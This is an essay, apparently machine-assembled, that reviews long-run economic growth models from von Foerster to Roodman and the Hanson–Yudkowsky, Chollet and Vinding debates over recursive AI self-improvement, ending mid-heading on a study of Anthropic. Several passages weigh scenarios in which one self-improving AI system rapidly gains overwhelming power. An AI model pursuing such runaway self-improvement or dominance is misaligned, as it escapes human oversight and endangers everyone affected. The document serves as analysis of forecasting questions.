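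On Kurzweil's milestone chart, the singularity always falls on the date the chart is drawn, whereas von Foerster and his colleagues derived their date from the data. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his time, could have predicted that date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The formula then worked for another generation. It gives 4.0 billion people for 1980, when there were nearly 4.5 billion. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still above the formula's figure in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it fell below it from about 1993. The gap then grew quickly, and for 2020 the formula gives 27 billion people, more than three times the real number.

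### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the curve an economic explanation. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and technology improves twice as fast. Kremer combined this with Malthus's assumption that population grows until it uses up whatever better technology provides. Population then grows in step with technology, and technology grows in proportion to population, so

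growth rate of population = *c* × population

where *c* is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth. It doesn't imply that large countries grow faster than small ones, because ideas spread. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology that other countries invented.

Kremer tested the equation on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Annual population growth was about 0.5 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line put growth near zero when population was near zero. If technology had improved at a constant rate regardless of population, he would have found no such relationship. He got similar results from three other sets of population estimates, from the period after 200 BC alone, and from Europe, China and India separately.

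These results are good evidence that growth sped up, but weaker evidence that it followed a single curve. If growth followed a single hyperbola, *c* would be the same in every period. The table shows the value of *c* that connects the start and end of each period in Kremer's figures.

| Period | Population, millions | Growth per year | *c*, per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000–10,000 BC | 1 to 4 | 0.0005% | 0.3% |
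| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 4 to 170 | 0.037% | 2.4% |
| AD 1–1650 | 170 to 545 | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| 1650–1900 | 545 to 1,625 | 0.44% | 0.5% |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 to 5,333 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

From 1650 to 1990, *c* hardly changed, but it was about ten times as high between 10,000 BC and AD 1 as it was between AD 1 and 1650. This difference barely affects Kremer's regressions, because growth before 1650 was so slow that even a large proportional error in it is tiny next to modern growth rates. In one version of his tests, he found signs of a break around 200 BC, which he thought might reflect the settlement of new land, biological evolution or chance. He also found a break in 1800, but only when he left out the data after 1960.

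Kremer also asked whether accumulated knowledge alone could have accelerated growth by speeding up further discoveries. To match the historical record, each doubling of technology would have had to make technology improve about eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War and no such speed-up followed, so he rejected this explanation. On his reading, growth accelerated because the population kept rising.

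This helps explain how growth could accelerate even if ideas were getting harder to find. If land accounts for a third of production, as Kremer assumed, doubling technology eventually supports eight times as many people. Progress then speeds up unless the next doubling is at least eight times as hard. With the stronger crowding effect that fits medieval England, however, doubling technology supports only 2.7 times as many people, so progress doesn't speed up if the next doubling is at least 2.7 times as hard.

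### Regions that lost contact

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut several populations off from one another. If Kremer is right, the largest region, with the most people, should have made the most progress by the time Columbus restored contact.

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
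| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to population, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

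That calculation assumes that size brings no other advantage, but a larger landmass also has more climates and more plants and animals to domesticate. The model also predicts the regions' ranking better than their population densities. When Kremer chose *c* to match the density of Europe, Asia and Africa, the model predicted only about a sixth of the actual density of the Americas. The match also required a *c* of 3.35% per billion people, more than six times the value from his regressions. The comparison therefore supports the idea that larger populations invent more, but not the exact form of his equation.

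### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides the same history into a few long periods of steady growth. It uses estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, going back to two million BC.

A sum of exponentials can produce periods of accelerating growth even if each part grows at a constant rate. Suppose a new sector makes up 0.1% of a nearly stagnant economy and doubles every 15 years. Hardly anyone would notice it for 75 years, but after 150 it would be as large as everything else combined, and from then on its growth rate would largely determine that of the whole economy.

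Hanson first modelled output as a sum of four exponentials. He preferred a second version with three, which combined an old sector *x* with a new sector *y* through the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). A larger *a* makes the transition sharper. He chose the parameter values that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output.

| Mode | Doubling time, four exponentials | Doubling time, preferred version | Start of dominance, preferred version |
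|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The estimated transition to farming is sharp, and the estimated transition to industry is very gradual. Hanson thought this made sense, because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while industry and farming helped each other.

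Both versions had an average error of less than 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But each has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three, so we would expect both versions to fit better even if history had followed one curve.

Hanson then asked what another mode would look like. In his preferred version, each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, if we count the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. After another jump of that size, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If people first noticed the change in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Depending on how he measured the length of past modes, the transition should have come in 1976 or 1996, or would come between 2067 and 2120.

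Hanson's forecasts rest on two or three past jumps, and they changed as he revised the model. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) forecast that the next doubling time would be between one month and four years. By December 2000, Hanson was suggesting "days, not years".

We can also now check one prediction of his preferred version. It puts the halfway point of the industrial transition in 2020, so growth should have kept rising after 2000. World output should then have doubled in about 13 years, but it took 19.

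### Roodman's simulated histories

The economist David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, returned to a single curve but added chance. He wrote it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. If *y* is gross world product, his equation is roughly

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B* + random shocks

where *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, which is Kremer's rule with output in place of population. Any value above 0 eventually leads to infinity. The table ignores the shocks and assumes that the next doubling takes 19 years.

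| *B* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | never |
| 0.1 | 93% | 284 years |
| 0.55 | 68% | 60 years |
| 1 | 50% | 38 years |

Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55. The shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars. Each one changes the level of output and so affects all later growth. The shocks also make a great difference to when output explodes. Of twenty simulated histories he plotted from 10,000 BC, one exploded by 3000 BC, and others still hadn't by AD 5000.

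When Roodman started the simulations from actual 2019 output, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by one of his colleagues, reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043.

Roodman did not expect infinite output, and recent growth gives a more specific reason to doubt the 2047 date. A smooth curve with *B* at 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of 6% to 7% a year in 2019, but actual growth had averaged 3.7% since 2000. The forecast therefore depends on growth soon returning to a trend it had already fallen well below.

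Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing the next figure with the model's simulations. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations that began in 1700. The next two figures, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile, and all four since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. The three high results in a row suggest, as Roodman concluded, that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern.

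Roodman also showed that explosive growth follows from fairly ordinary economics. Robert Solow's standard growth model from the 1950s assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever happens to the economy. Roodman let people invest output in technology too. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If everyone invests enough to double all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and each is twice as productive. The larger output then allows larger investments. Over successive generations, output grows fourfold to 4, ninefold to 36 and 49-fold to 1,764.

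### How good are the world figures?

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman used largely the same numbers, so their results don't confirm one another independently. Estimates of world output before 1800 are mostly estimates of population. The economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) based his output estimates on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson built on DeLong's estimates. Roodman's series begins with the same four million people in 10,000 BC, multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 each.

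The population figures are largely guesses. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six datasets and calls the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplied most of Kremer's early figures, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." DeLong's reading list for his students, *WEEK 2* (2026), describes the longest-run data as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

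The population estimate for AD 1 is especially important because it determines whether growth appears to have sped up during the farming era. The table uses three published estimates for that year, all reproduced by Kremer. In each case, it uses the same populations for 10,000 BC (4 million) and 1500 (425 million).

| Source | People in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC–AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1–1500 |
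|---|---|---|---|
| Deevey | 133 million | 0.035% | 0.077% |
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| Durand | 300 million | 0.043% | 0.023% |

Growth speeds up after AD 1 with the first two estimates but slows down with the third, though only slightly if we also use Durand's higher figure for 1500. So whether we find any acceleration between the spread of farming and the voyages of Columbus depends on which of the three estimates we use.

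Kremer anticipated this kind of worry. If historians put population too low at some date, growth after that date will look too fast, so random errors make small populations seem to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what he found. He also thought McEvedy and Jones were unlikely to have made up figures that fit a hyperbola, because they pictured history as bursts of growth followed by plateaus. Both points are reasonable answers to the charge that bad data created his result, but they don't establish how many people were alive in AD 1.

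Leaving out periods of decline also makes growth look more regular on a chart than it was. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses DeLong's figures to compare the doubling time of world output with its size, but omits brief periods when output fell. In the countries with good records, periods of decline were an important part of pre-industrial growth.

### One curve or a few breaks?

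In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence that long-run growth followed a hyperbola. He wrote that Kremer's estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also looked at archaeological data that economists had not used before, and judged the best-grounded series to be weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Kremer's model, he found, may not predict a hyperbola if recent data are used to set one of its main parameters. It also probably exaggerates the role of innovation in early growth, since farmers also produced more by clearing land and spreading existing crops.

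Garfinkel wrote that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution is "at least as consistent with the evidence" as a long hyperbolic trend, but he did not claim that it fits better. In the discussion that followed, he reported that fitting Roodman's kind of equation to population data up to 1700 gave an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes both exponential growth and considerable acceleration.

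In his comments on Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to show much, but he wasn't persuaded that breaks were more likely. He pointed out that a model with three exponentials has many more adjustable parameters. It also fits badly after 1500, where the data are best, because growth rose over several centuries instead of jumping. He suspected that people took the model seriously mainly because they already thought of the agricultural and industrial revolutions as separate events. He did see a good reason to expect a break when farming began, since food that people grow can increase much faster than food they find.

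Garfinkel answered that a transition might easily take a few centuries. He added that the years after 1500 were unusual because crops such as potatoes and maize had just crossed the Atlantic, which probably sped up population growth independently of any long-run curve.

Roodman also replied, and thought Garfinkel's test was too narrow. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output, so that *B* equals 1. But growth is super-exponential for any *B* above 0, and Roodman's own estimate was only 0.55. Evidence against Kremer's exact rule therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. Roodman also complained that almost nobody except Kremer had stated how large a model's errors should be, which makes it hard to say which model fits better. He granted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that the data may be too poor for sophisticated mathematics to add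 much.

He is right that the sign of *B* matters more than its exact value. But the early data are too weak to establish even the sign for the farming era, as Garfinkel's range shows. We can be fairly confident only that farmers' numbers grew far faster than hunters' had, and that industrial economies grew faster again. Either a smooth curve with *B* above 0 or two breaks in the growth rate would produce both changes.

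Breaks don't rule out another acceleration either, as Hanson's forecast shows, but they change what we should look for. On a single curve, a larger economy is enough to bring faster growth. If growth speeds up only at breaks, the economy could become much larger without growing any faster until somebody found a new way of producing things.

### Why the acceleration stopped

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020, according to Roodman. The blogger Scott Alexander plotted the doubling time of the world economy and found that it stopped shrinking in about 1960. He explained this with Kremer's feedback loop, in which more output supports more people, more people have more ideas, and more ideas raise output. The first of these links broke in the twentieth century, when couples who could afford more children began to have fewer.

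Kremer had already worked out how this could happen. His simple model assumes that population adjusts at once to better technology, but there is a limit to how fast people can have children. As technology speeds up, it eventually grows faster than population, and income per person rises. Above some level of income, people choose smaller families and population growth falls, although technology may keep speeding up for a while because of the people already born. A reader of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* objected that Roodman had no paradox to explain, since Kremer had adjusted his model to allow for falling birth rates.

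Growth became steady instead of stopping because, in Jones's equation, technology grows at a constant rate when the number of researchers does. For growth to accelerate, the number of researchers must grow at an increasing rate, which was possible only while extra output led to extra people. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this accounts for both the acceleration of the last 10,000 years and the constant growth of income per person in the leading economies over the last 150.

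Those 150 years also show that the 1960 date applies only to the world as a whole. In the richest countries, growth in income per person had stopped accelerating by about 1880. Growth in the world total kept accelerating because other countries were catching up and their populations were growing.

If this explanation is correct, steady growth may not last. Companies can hire more researchers, as chip makers did, for a time even if the population is flat, but not forever. The United Nations now expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

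The timing fits the theory well, but this is a single event, and other things changed in the same decades. Roodman also thinks that technology may be approaching its limits, or that the slowdown may be a pause of a century or so, like earlier pauses that ended in a burst of innovation.

### Could AI restart it?

Alexander suggested that AI could restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers. Industrial societies turned their wealth into machines instead of children, and machines such as tractors can't invent anything. If AI systems could do research, money would again buy researchers, and their discoveries would produce more money. Growth could then return to its hyperbolic path even if the systems were no more intelligent than people. This is the feedback in Solomonoff's model, applied to the whole economy.

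The historical record gives this argument some support, because larger populations seem to have made faster progress. But it can't show that AI systems would be good substitutes for human researchers, or that they would escape the need for experiments, factories and land. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* adds that such forecasts depend on a knife-edge condition, like the one in Jones's equation. Once AI replaces all labour, growth explodes only if doubling every input that investment can increase more than doubles output.

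Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary of Davidson's report, makes a more cautious argument that doesn't depend on any of these models. Growth has sped up greatly over history and nobody fully understands why, so we should assign some probability to its speeding up again. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't estimate when that might happen or how fast growth might become.

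Physical limits would end any such acceleration, and steady growth too. If world output kept doubling every 19 years, it would be 10^80 times as large as today in about 5,000 years. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy the size of the present world's. At Hanson's doubling time of 2.3 weeks, output would reach that level in 12 years. Hanson thought an economy in the next mode would very probably reach fundamental limits within a few decades.

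Growth could also damage what it depends on long before then. The technical paper behind Roodman's post, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), adds natural resources that production uses up to the model. Output still takes off, but the boom exhausts the resources and the economy collapses. Roodman hoped this was unrealistic, since the model doesn't let people change their behaviour as resources run short. But the model does show that an equation can reproduce the acceleration of the past 10,000 years without predicting that output will rise for ever.

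## What can human history tell us about the growth of intelligence?

Human history can't show directly how fast intelligence would grow if minds could redesign themselves, because human minds have never done so. Figures for population, output and technology record what people achieved with brains that barely changed between the first farmers and the engineers who built the first computers.

Yudkowsky thinks human history understates what improving minds would do. His critics reply that if civilisation advanced so far without better brains, then tools, institutions and shared knowledge must matter more than brains.

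### Progress with an unchanged brain

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky points out that civilisation has never been able to reinvest its gains in the brain itself. Farming, writing and science all made later discoveries easier, but people couldn't use them to give themselves faster neurons, larger brains or better mental wiring. An AI could make all three kinds of improvement to itself. Whether its growth continues or stalls depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which are how much further ability it gains from those improvements.

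Yudkowsky expects the largest returns from better-designed minds, somewhat smaller returns from larger or faster minds, and the smallest from extra copies of the same mind. He reasons that no number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human engineer.

Yudkowsky had made a similar case to Hanson in a 2008 exchange of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He calls the brain a "protected" level because discoveries build on one another while the brain that makes them stays the same. He compares this to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at a constant speed, so the distance covered grows linearly. If his speed were proportional to the distance already covered, the distance would grow exponentially. In the same way, if fixed brains produce exponential progress, brains that improved with each discovery should produce something faster.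 This is the same argument as the one from Moore's Law to runaway growth, applied to all of civilisation instead of the chip industry.

The argument depends on how much brains contribute to progress, and we can't learn that from history. Suppose the pace of progress equals *B*^*a* × *T*, where *B* is the quality of brains, *a* measures how much brains matter, and *T* stands for everything else. If we set *B* at 1 for all of recorded history, *B*^*a* is also 1, whatever the value of *a*.

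| How much brains matter (*a*) | Effect on past progress | Effect of doubling *B* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1× | 1.4× |
| 1 | 1× | 2× |
| 2 | 1× | 4× |

Every row fits the historical record equally well. The unchanged brain is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend past growth, but it isn't evidence that better brains would cause an explosion. We need evidence from a period in which brains changed to support that claim.

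### What hominid evolution shows

Brains did change during the evolution of the hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. Yudkowsky argues that fairly modest changes brought very large gains in ability, and that the gains didn't get much harder to find. The step from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took another 1.8 million. If each improvement had needed ten times as much evolution as the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

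Someone could object that these species are arbitrary markers, and that the second step may have been a smaller improvement. Yudkowsky replies that brain sizes, tools and traces of campfires all suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress, though he admits this is hard to quantify.

He also argues from the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor using less energy, and the brain would shrink. But hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy for much of that time. In *New report*, a short summary of the paper, Yudkowsky warns that this doesn't show how much intelligence a larger brain adds. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees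 comes from better wiring, which made a larger brain more worth having.

Genetics also limits how small the gains could have been. A mutation that raises the average number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole species, and doing so takes roughly 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. The table uses a population of 100,000.

| Advantage (*s*) | Chance of spreading | Generations needed |
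|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 768 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,303 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 7,675 |

If later improvements to the brain had brought much smaller advantages, most would have died out and the rest would have spread very slowly, so brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

This is the best historical evidence in Yudkowsky's case, but it measures surviving children, not intelligence. If people preferred clever partners, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring, which Yudkowsky accepts would weaken the inference. Selection for better brains may also have grown stronger as hominids came to depend more on intelligence, in which case progress could have stayed steady even as improvements became harder. He answers that the human brain still looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, not a new organ. Genetic evidence could weaken his case if it showed that the last steps towards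 modern humans needed many more helpful mutations than earlier steps of a similar size.

Brain growth also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and Yudkowsky concludes that very recent evolution has not strongly favoured larger brains. Difficult births may be part of the reason, but he grants that the benefits of extra thinking, or of extra brain tissue, may have levelled off.

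Even on Yudkowsky's reading, natural selection improved hominids, rather than hominids improving themselves, and its pace didn't depend on how clever they had become. He therefore has to add that an AI would progress faster if it got better at finding improvements as it got smarter. He expects engineers to have an easier time than evolution, which can't plan ahead and almost never produces a freely rotating wheel. This seems reasonable, but his argument also requires improvements beyond the human level to be about as easy to find as those that led up to it. He sees no reason for the difficulty to jump just there. He also takes people's poor performance at simple tasks, such as multiplying three-digit numbers in their heads, as a sign that there is plenty of room for improvement, though fossils can't confirm either point.

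### Clever individuals or shared knowledge?

Another explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees is that people can talk and write, so knowledge accumulates over generations, and there are far more people than chimpanzees to add to it. The more of our success we credit to shared knowledge, the less we can credit to the individual brain. And if learning to share knowledge was a one-time threshold, AI can't repeat the gain our ancestors made by crossing it.

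Yudkowsky agrees that nobody could discover and harness electricity alone, but he doubts that we have already gained all the benefits of sharing knowledge. Each person spends years learning what others already know, while an AI could copy a complete skill to thousands of other AIs. He suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold, but acknowledges that the first 1% may have brought most of the benefit. The fossil and historical records don't show which view is right.

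Yudkowsky looked for evidence in how well people think in groups. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a single game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human groups combine their thinking very inefficiently, so an AI might need far less than humanity's total brainpower to compete with humanity. But Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and Yudkowsky later added that this weakens the evidence substantially.

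Readers of Yudkowsky's summary had other doubts. One suggested that a better experiment would measure how much strength each extra player adds, by having teams of two, three and four rated players play many games against individuals. Another pointed to the physics laboratory CERN, where thousands of people may contribute for 20 years to a single result that no small team could produce. Voting on chess moves may be an unusually bad way to use a crowd, because most voters study the same few moves.

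### Hanson's case against a single winner

Hanson thinks AI could greatly speed up growth, and he expects the next growth mode to be much faster than the present one. But he thinks the speed-up will spread across an economy, as earlier ones did, and that a single system is very unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. In 2008 he put the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He took Yudkowsky's figure to be more than 10%.

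Robin Hanson asked his readers to imagine UberTool, a company that secretly uses its tools to improve one another until it can take over most of the world's industries. The closest real example he knew was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, many years before most people had heard of them. If a small group with a feedback loop and a long head start could get far ahead of the rest of the world, Engelbart's team should have done so. Instead, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

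Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ideas, and the small insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from traveling forward in time to see a demonstration of a modern computer.

Yudkowsky thought the example fitted his view, because Engelbart's tools only slightly improved the team's ability to make better ones and left their brains unchanged. We can't decide between these explanations from one failed project, but it shows that a feedback loop and a head start are not sufficient.

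Hanson also argues that knowledge leaks to competitors. The first living things seem to have eliminated every rival form of life, but farmers and industrialists had neighbours who copied them. Yudkowsky agrees that leaks matter. When he wrote in 2013, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that richer countries had already produced. Chimpanzees couldn't import helpful human genes, so they fell further behind.

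Whether AI developers are more like countries or more like species depends on how easily they can copy one another's improvements, which we can observe. If rivals keep catching up with each advance, that supports Hanson's view. If one developer's lead keeps growing because its systems make improvements that nobody else can use, he is probably wrong. In either case, we still wouldn't know how fast AI as a whole will improve, since an entire economy of AI systems could start improving rapidly together.

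### Which past should we compare AI with?

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to use history. Hanson favours what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they ask when they finished last year than if they plan each trip in detail. For AI, Hanson's similar cases are earlier jumps in growth, including the arrival of farming and industry. He trusts concepts that economists have tested on many cases more than those that Yudkowsky had devised himself and few others had used. He gave the pattern of past jumps a 25% to 50% chance of failing to continue, though.

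Yudkowsky's reply is based on an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. For some years, the United States had lower unemployment when inflation was higher. When the central bank tried to exploit this by accepting more inflation, employers and workers began to expect it, and the relationship changed. Lucas concluded that a trend is a safe guide only while its causes stay the same. Progress has so far depended on people who think at a fixed speed. Yudkowsky calculates that minds running a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he finds it absurd to expect that they would still take the usual year and a half or so to develop the next generation of chips.

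He could believe, for example, that the world economy would double every seven years or so, instead of every 15, if companies introduced a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. He thought a self-improving AI would have a far larger effect, so he objected to predicting a doubling time of one month whichever invention came next. Hanson answered that his forecast was for the case in which we don't know what the next invention will be, and that he had never claimed the invention didn't matter.

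Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less than they seemed to. Hanson's forecast is reasonable for someone who knows only that another big change is coming, while Yudkowsky's is a claim about one particular change. But Yudkowsky also has a good objection to the outside view, that everyone who takes it seems to choose a different comparison. Kurzweil chooses Moore's Law, Hanson chooses farming and industry, and some sceptics choose failed prophecies of a new world. We can't learn from the historical record which of these AI belongs with. To choose, we need a theory of what causes growth, which the outside view was supposed to let us avoid.

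### Chollet's case that science already improves itself

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, argued that we can already observe recursive improvement in science. Scientists use existing knowledge and instruments to produce better ones, and they have more computers and colleagues than ever. Yet he thinks progress is only linear, with physics advancing about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. As knowledge grows, people need longer training, specialise more narrowly and find it harder to coordinate. He expects similar bottlenecks to hold back any self-improving AI. His idea of recursion is even broader than Ord's, since it doesn't require AI.

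Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, had earlier built a simple model of why science slows down. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each has 100 points of effort to use on the discoveries that bring the most impact. In his simulations, the first researcher scored 801 points on average, the second 310 and the third 246. He concluded that impact falls exponentially, so even linear progress requires exponentially growing effort.

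But his own figures don't fall exponentially. They are much closer to a square-root law, in which total impact doubles when total effort quadruples. We get the same law if we work out the average result of his rules mathematically.

| Researcher | Chollet's simulation | Exponential fall | Square-root law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 801 | 801 | 816 |
| 2nd | 310 | 310 | 338 |
| 3rd | 246 | 120 | 259 |

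The difference matters because the square root of an exponentially growing quantity also grows exponentially, at half the rate. With exponentially growing effort, his model therefore gives exponential progress that levels off once researchers have made most of the valuable discoveries. If an AI's research effort were proportional to what it had already discovered, the model would give linear progress followed by a halt. That is still not an explosion, but the halt follows from the assumption that the number of discoveries is limited. Chollet allows for new fields, but he assumes that their number is limited too.

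He wrote that he had chosen random values because he had no data, and later added a note that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supported his hypothesis. A larger difficulty is that scientific progress, like intelligence, has no agreed unit. Where engineers do have such a unit, exponential effort has sometimes brought exponential results. Chips, for example, improved faster than research effort grew. Eth and Davidson find that the same is probably true of AI software.

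### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. Chollet had written that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice, and Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world output refutes this. The graph does refute the general claim, at least for the last two centuries, but it doesn't show that knowledge has grown exponentially, because the number of workers and machines was growing too.

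He broadly agreed that recent science has made only linear progress, but blamed how people organise it and didn't expect a single AI to have the same trouble. This is one of the weaker parts of his reply. Research productivity has also fallen in the chip industry, where companies had strong commercial reasons to organise their work well. Some of the difficulty probably lies in the problems themselves, and an AI would face it too.

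Chollet also argued that people with extremely high IQs don't have extreme power over the world, so intelligence alone can't be decisive. Yudkowsky convincingly replies that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. By Chollet's reasoning, someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees would conclude that no ape could ever reach the Moon.

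MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as a case of one system surpassing a civilisation. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries. This disproves the claim that no single system can greatly surpass humanity's combined efforts. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games and immediately determine who won each one, so AlphaGo Zero is better evidence about research that computers can check quickly than about research that has to wait for experiments.

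### Where does intelligence reside?

The philosopher Magnus Vinding distinguishes between intelligence as an individual's mental abilities and intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. This distinction helps explain why people on different sides of these arguments so often fail to address each other's points. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes intelligence in both senses, but the second also includes factories, fuel, instruments and the work of many thousands of people.

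Vinding builds a model of progress on each meaning of intelligence. In the first, individual mental ability is the main bottleneck, so growth explodes once machines surpass people at enough mental tasks. In the second, mental ability is only one of many bottlenecks, and progress continues at roughly its usual pace because energy, manufacturing and equipment still limit it. He finds the second model more plausible. Brains have not improved much in 20,000 years while tools and culture have changed enormously, so he credits them with most of the progress.

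Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, but neither conclusion follows from it. If a car gets faster over the years because the roads improve, we learn that roads matter, but not what a better engine would do. Chollet's statement that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI research has the same weakness, because nobody has tried the research with better brains. And if we define intelligence as the ability of a whole civilisation, then improving one mind by definition improves only a part of it, but how large a part is still an open question.

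Vinding's other main argument doesn't depend on a definition. Computers have surpassed people at arithmetic and memory for decades, and they do a growing share of the work in science, yet the world economy has grown more slowly since the 1960s. If mental ability were the main bottleneck, he would expect growth to have risen. This is some evidence for his view, but Amdahl's law could also explain why growth hasn't risen, because the thinking that people still do limits the overall speedup. The two models' predictions would differ clearly only once machines did nearly all the thinking. If growth then stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view, while a sharp rise would be strong evidence against Vinding's.

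We can also look for the bottleneck in present-day research. Yudkowsky observes that most laboratories close at night, leaving their equipment idle. In those fields, faster thinking should bring faster progress. But astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators, so thinking twice as fast might not speed up their research. The importance of individual minds therefore varies by field, and we can't use an average over all of human history to determine how much they matter in AI research.

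## Is AI already speeding up its own development, and can the process run away?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. The most detailed study so far found that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled in a year and that AI was the main cause. Nobody knows whether the process can run away. The pace would double early in an intelligence explosion, but it would also double if AI raised researchers' productivity once and the gains then stopped.

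### METR's study of Anthropic

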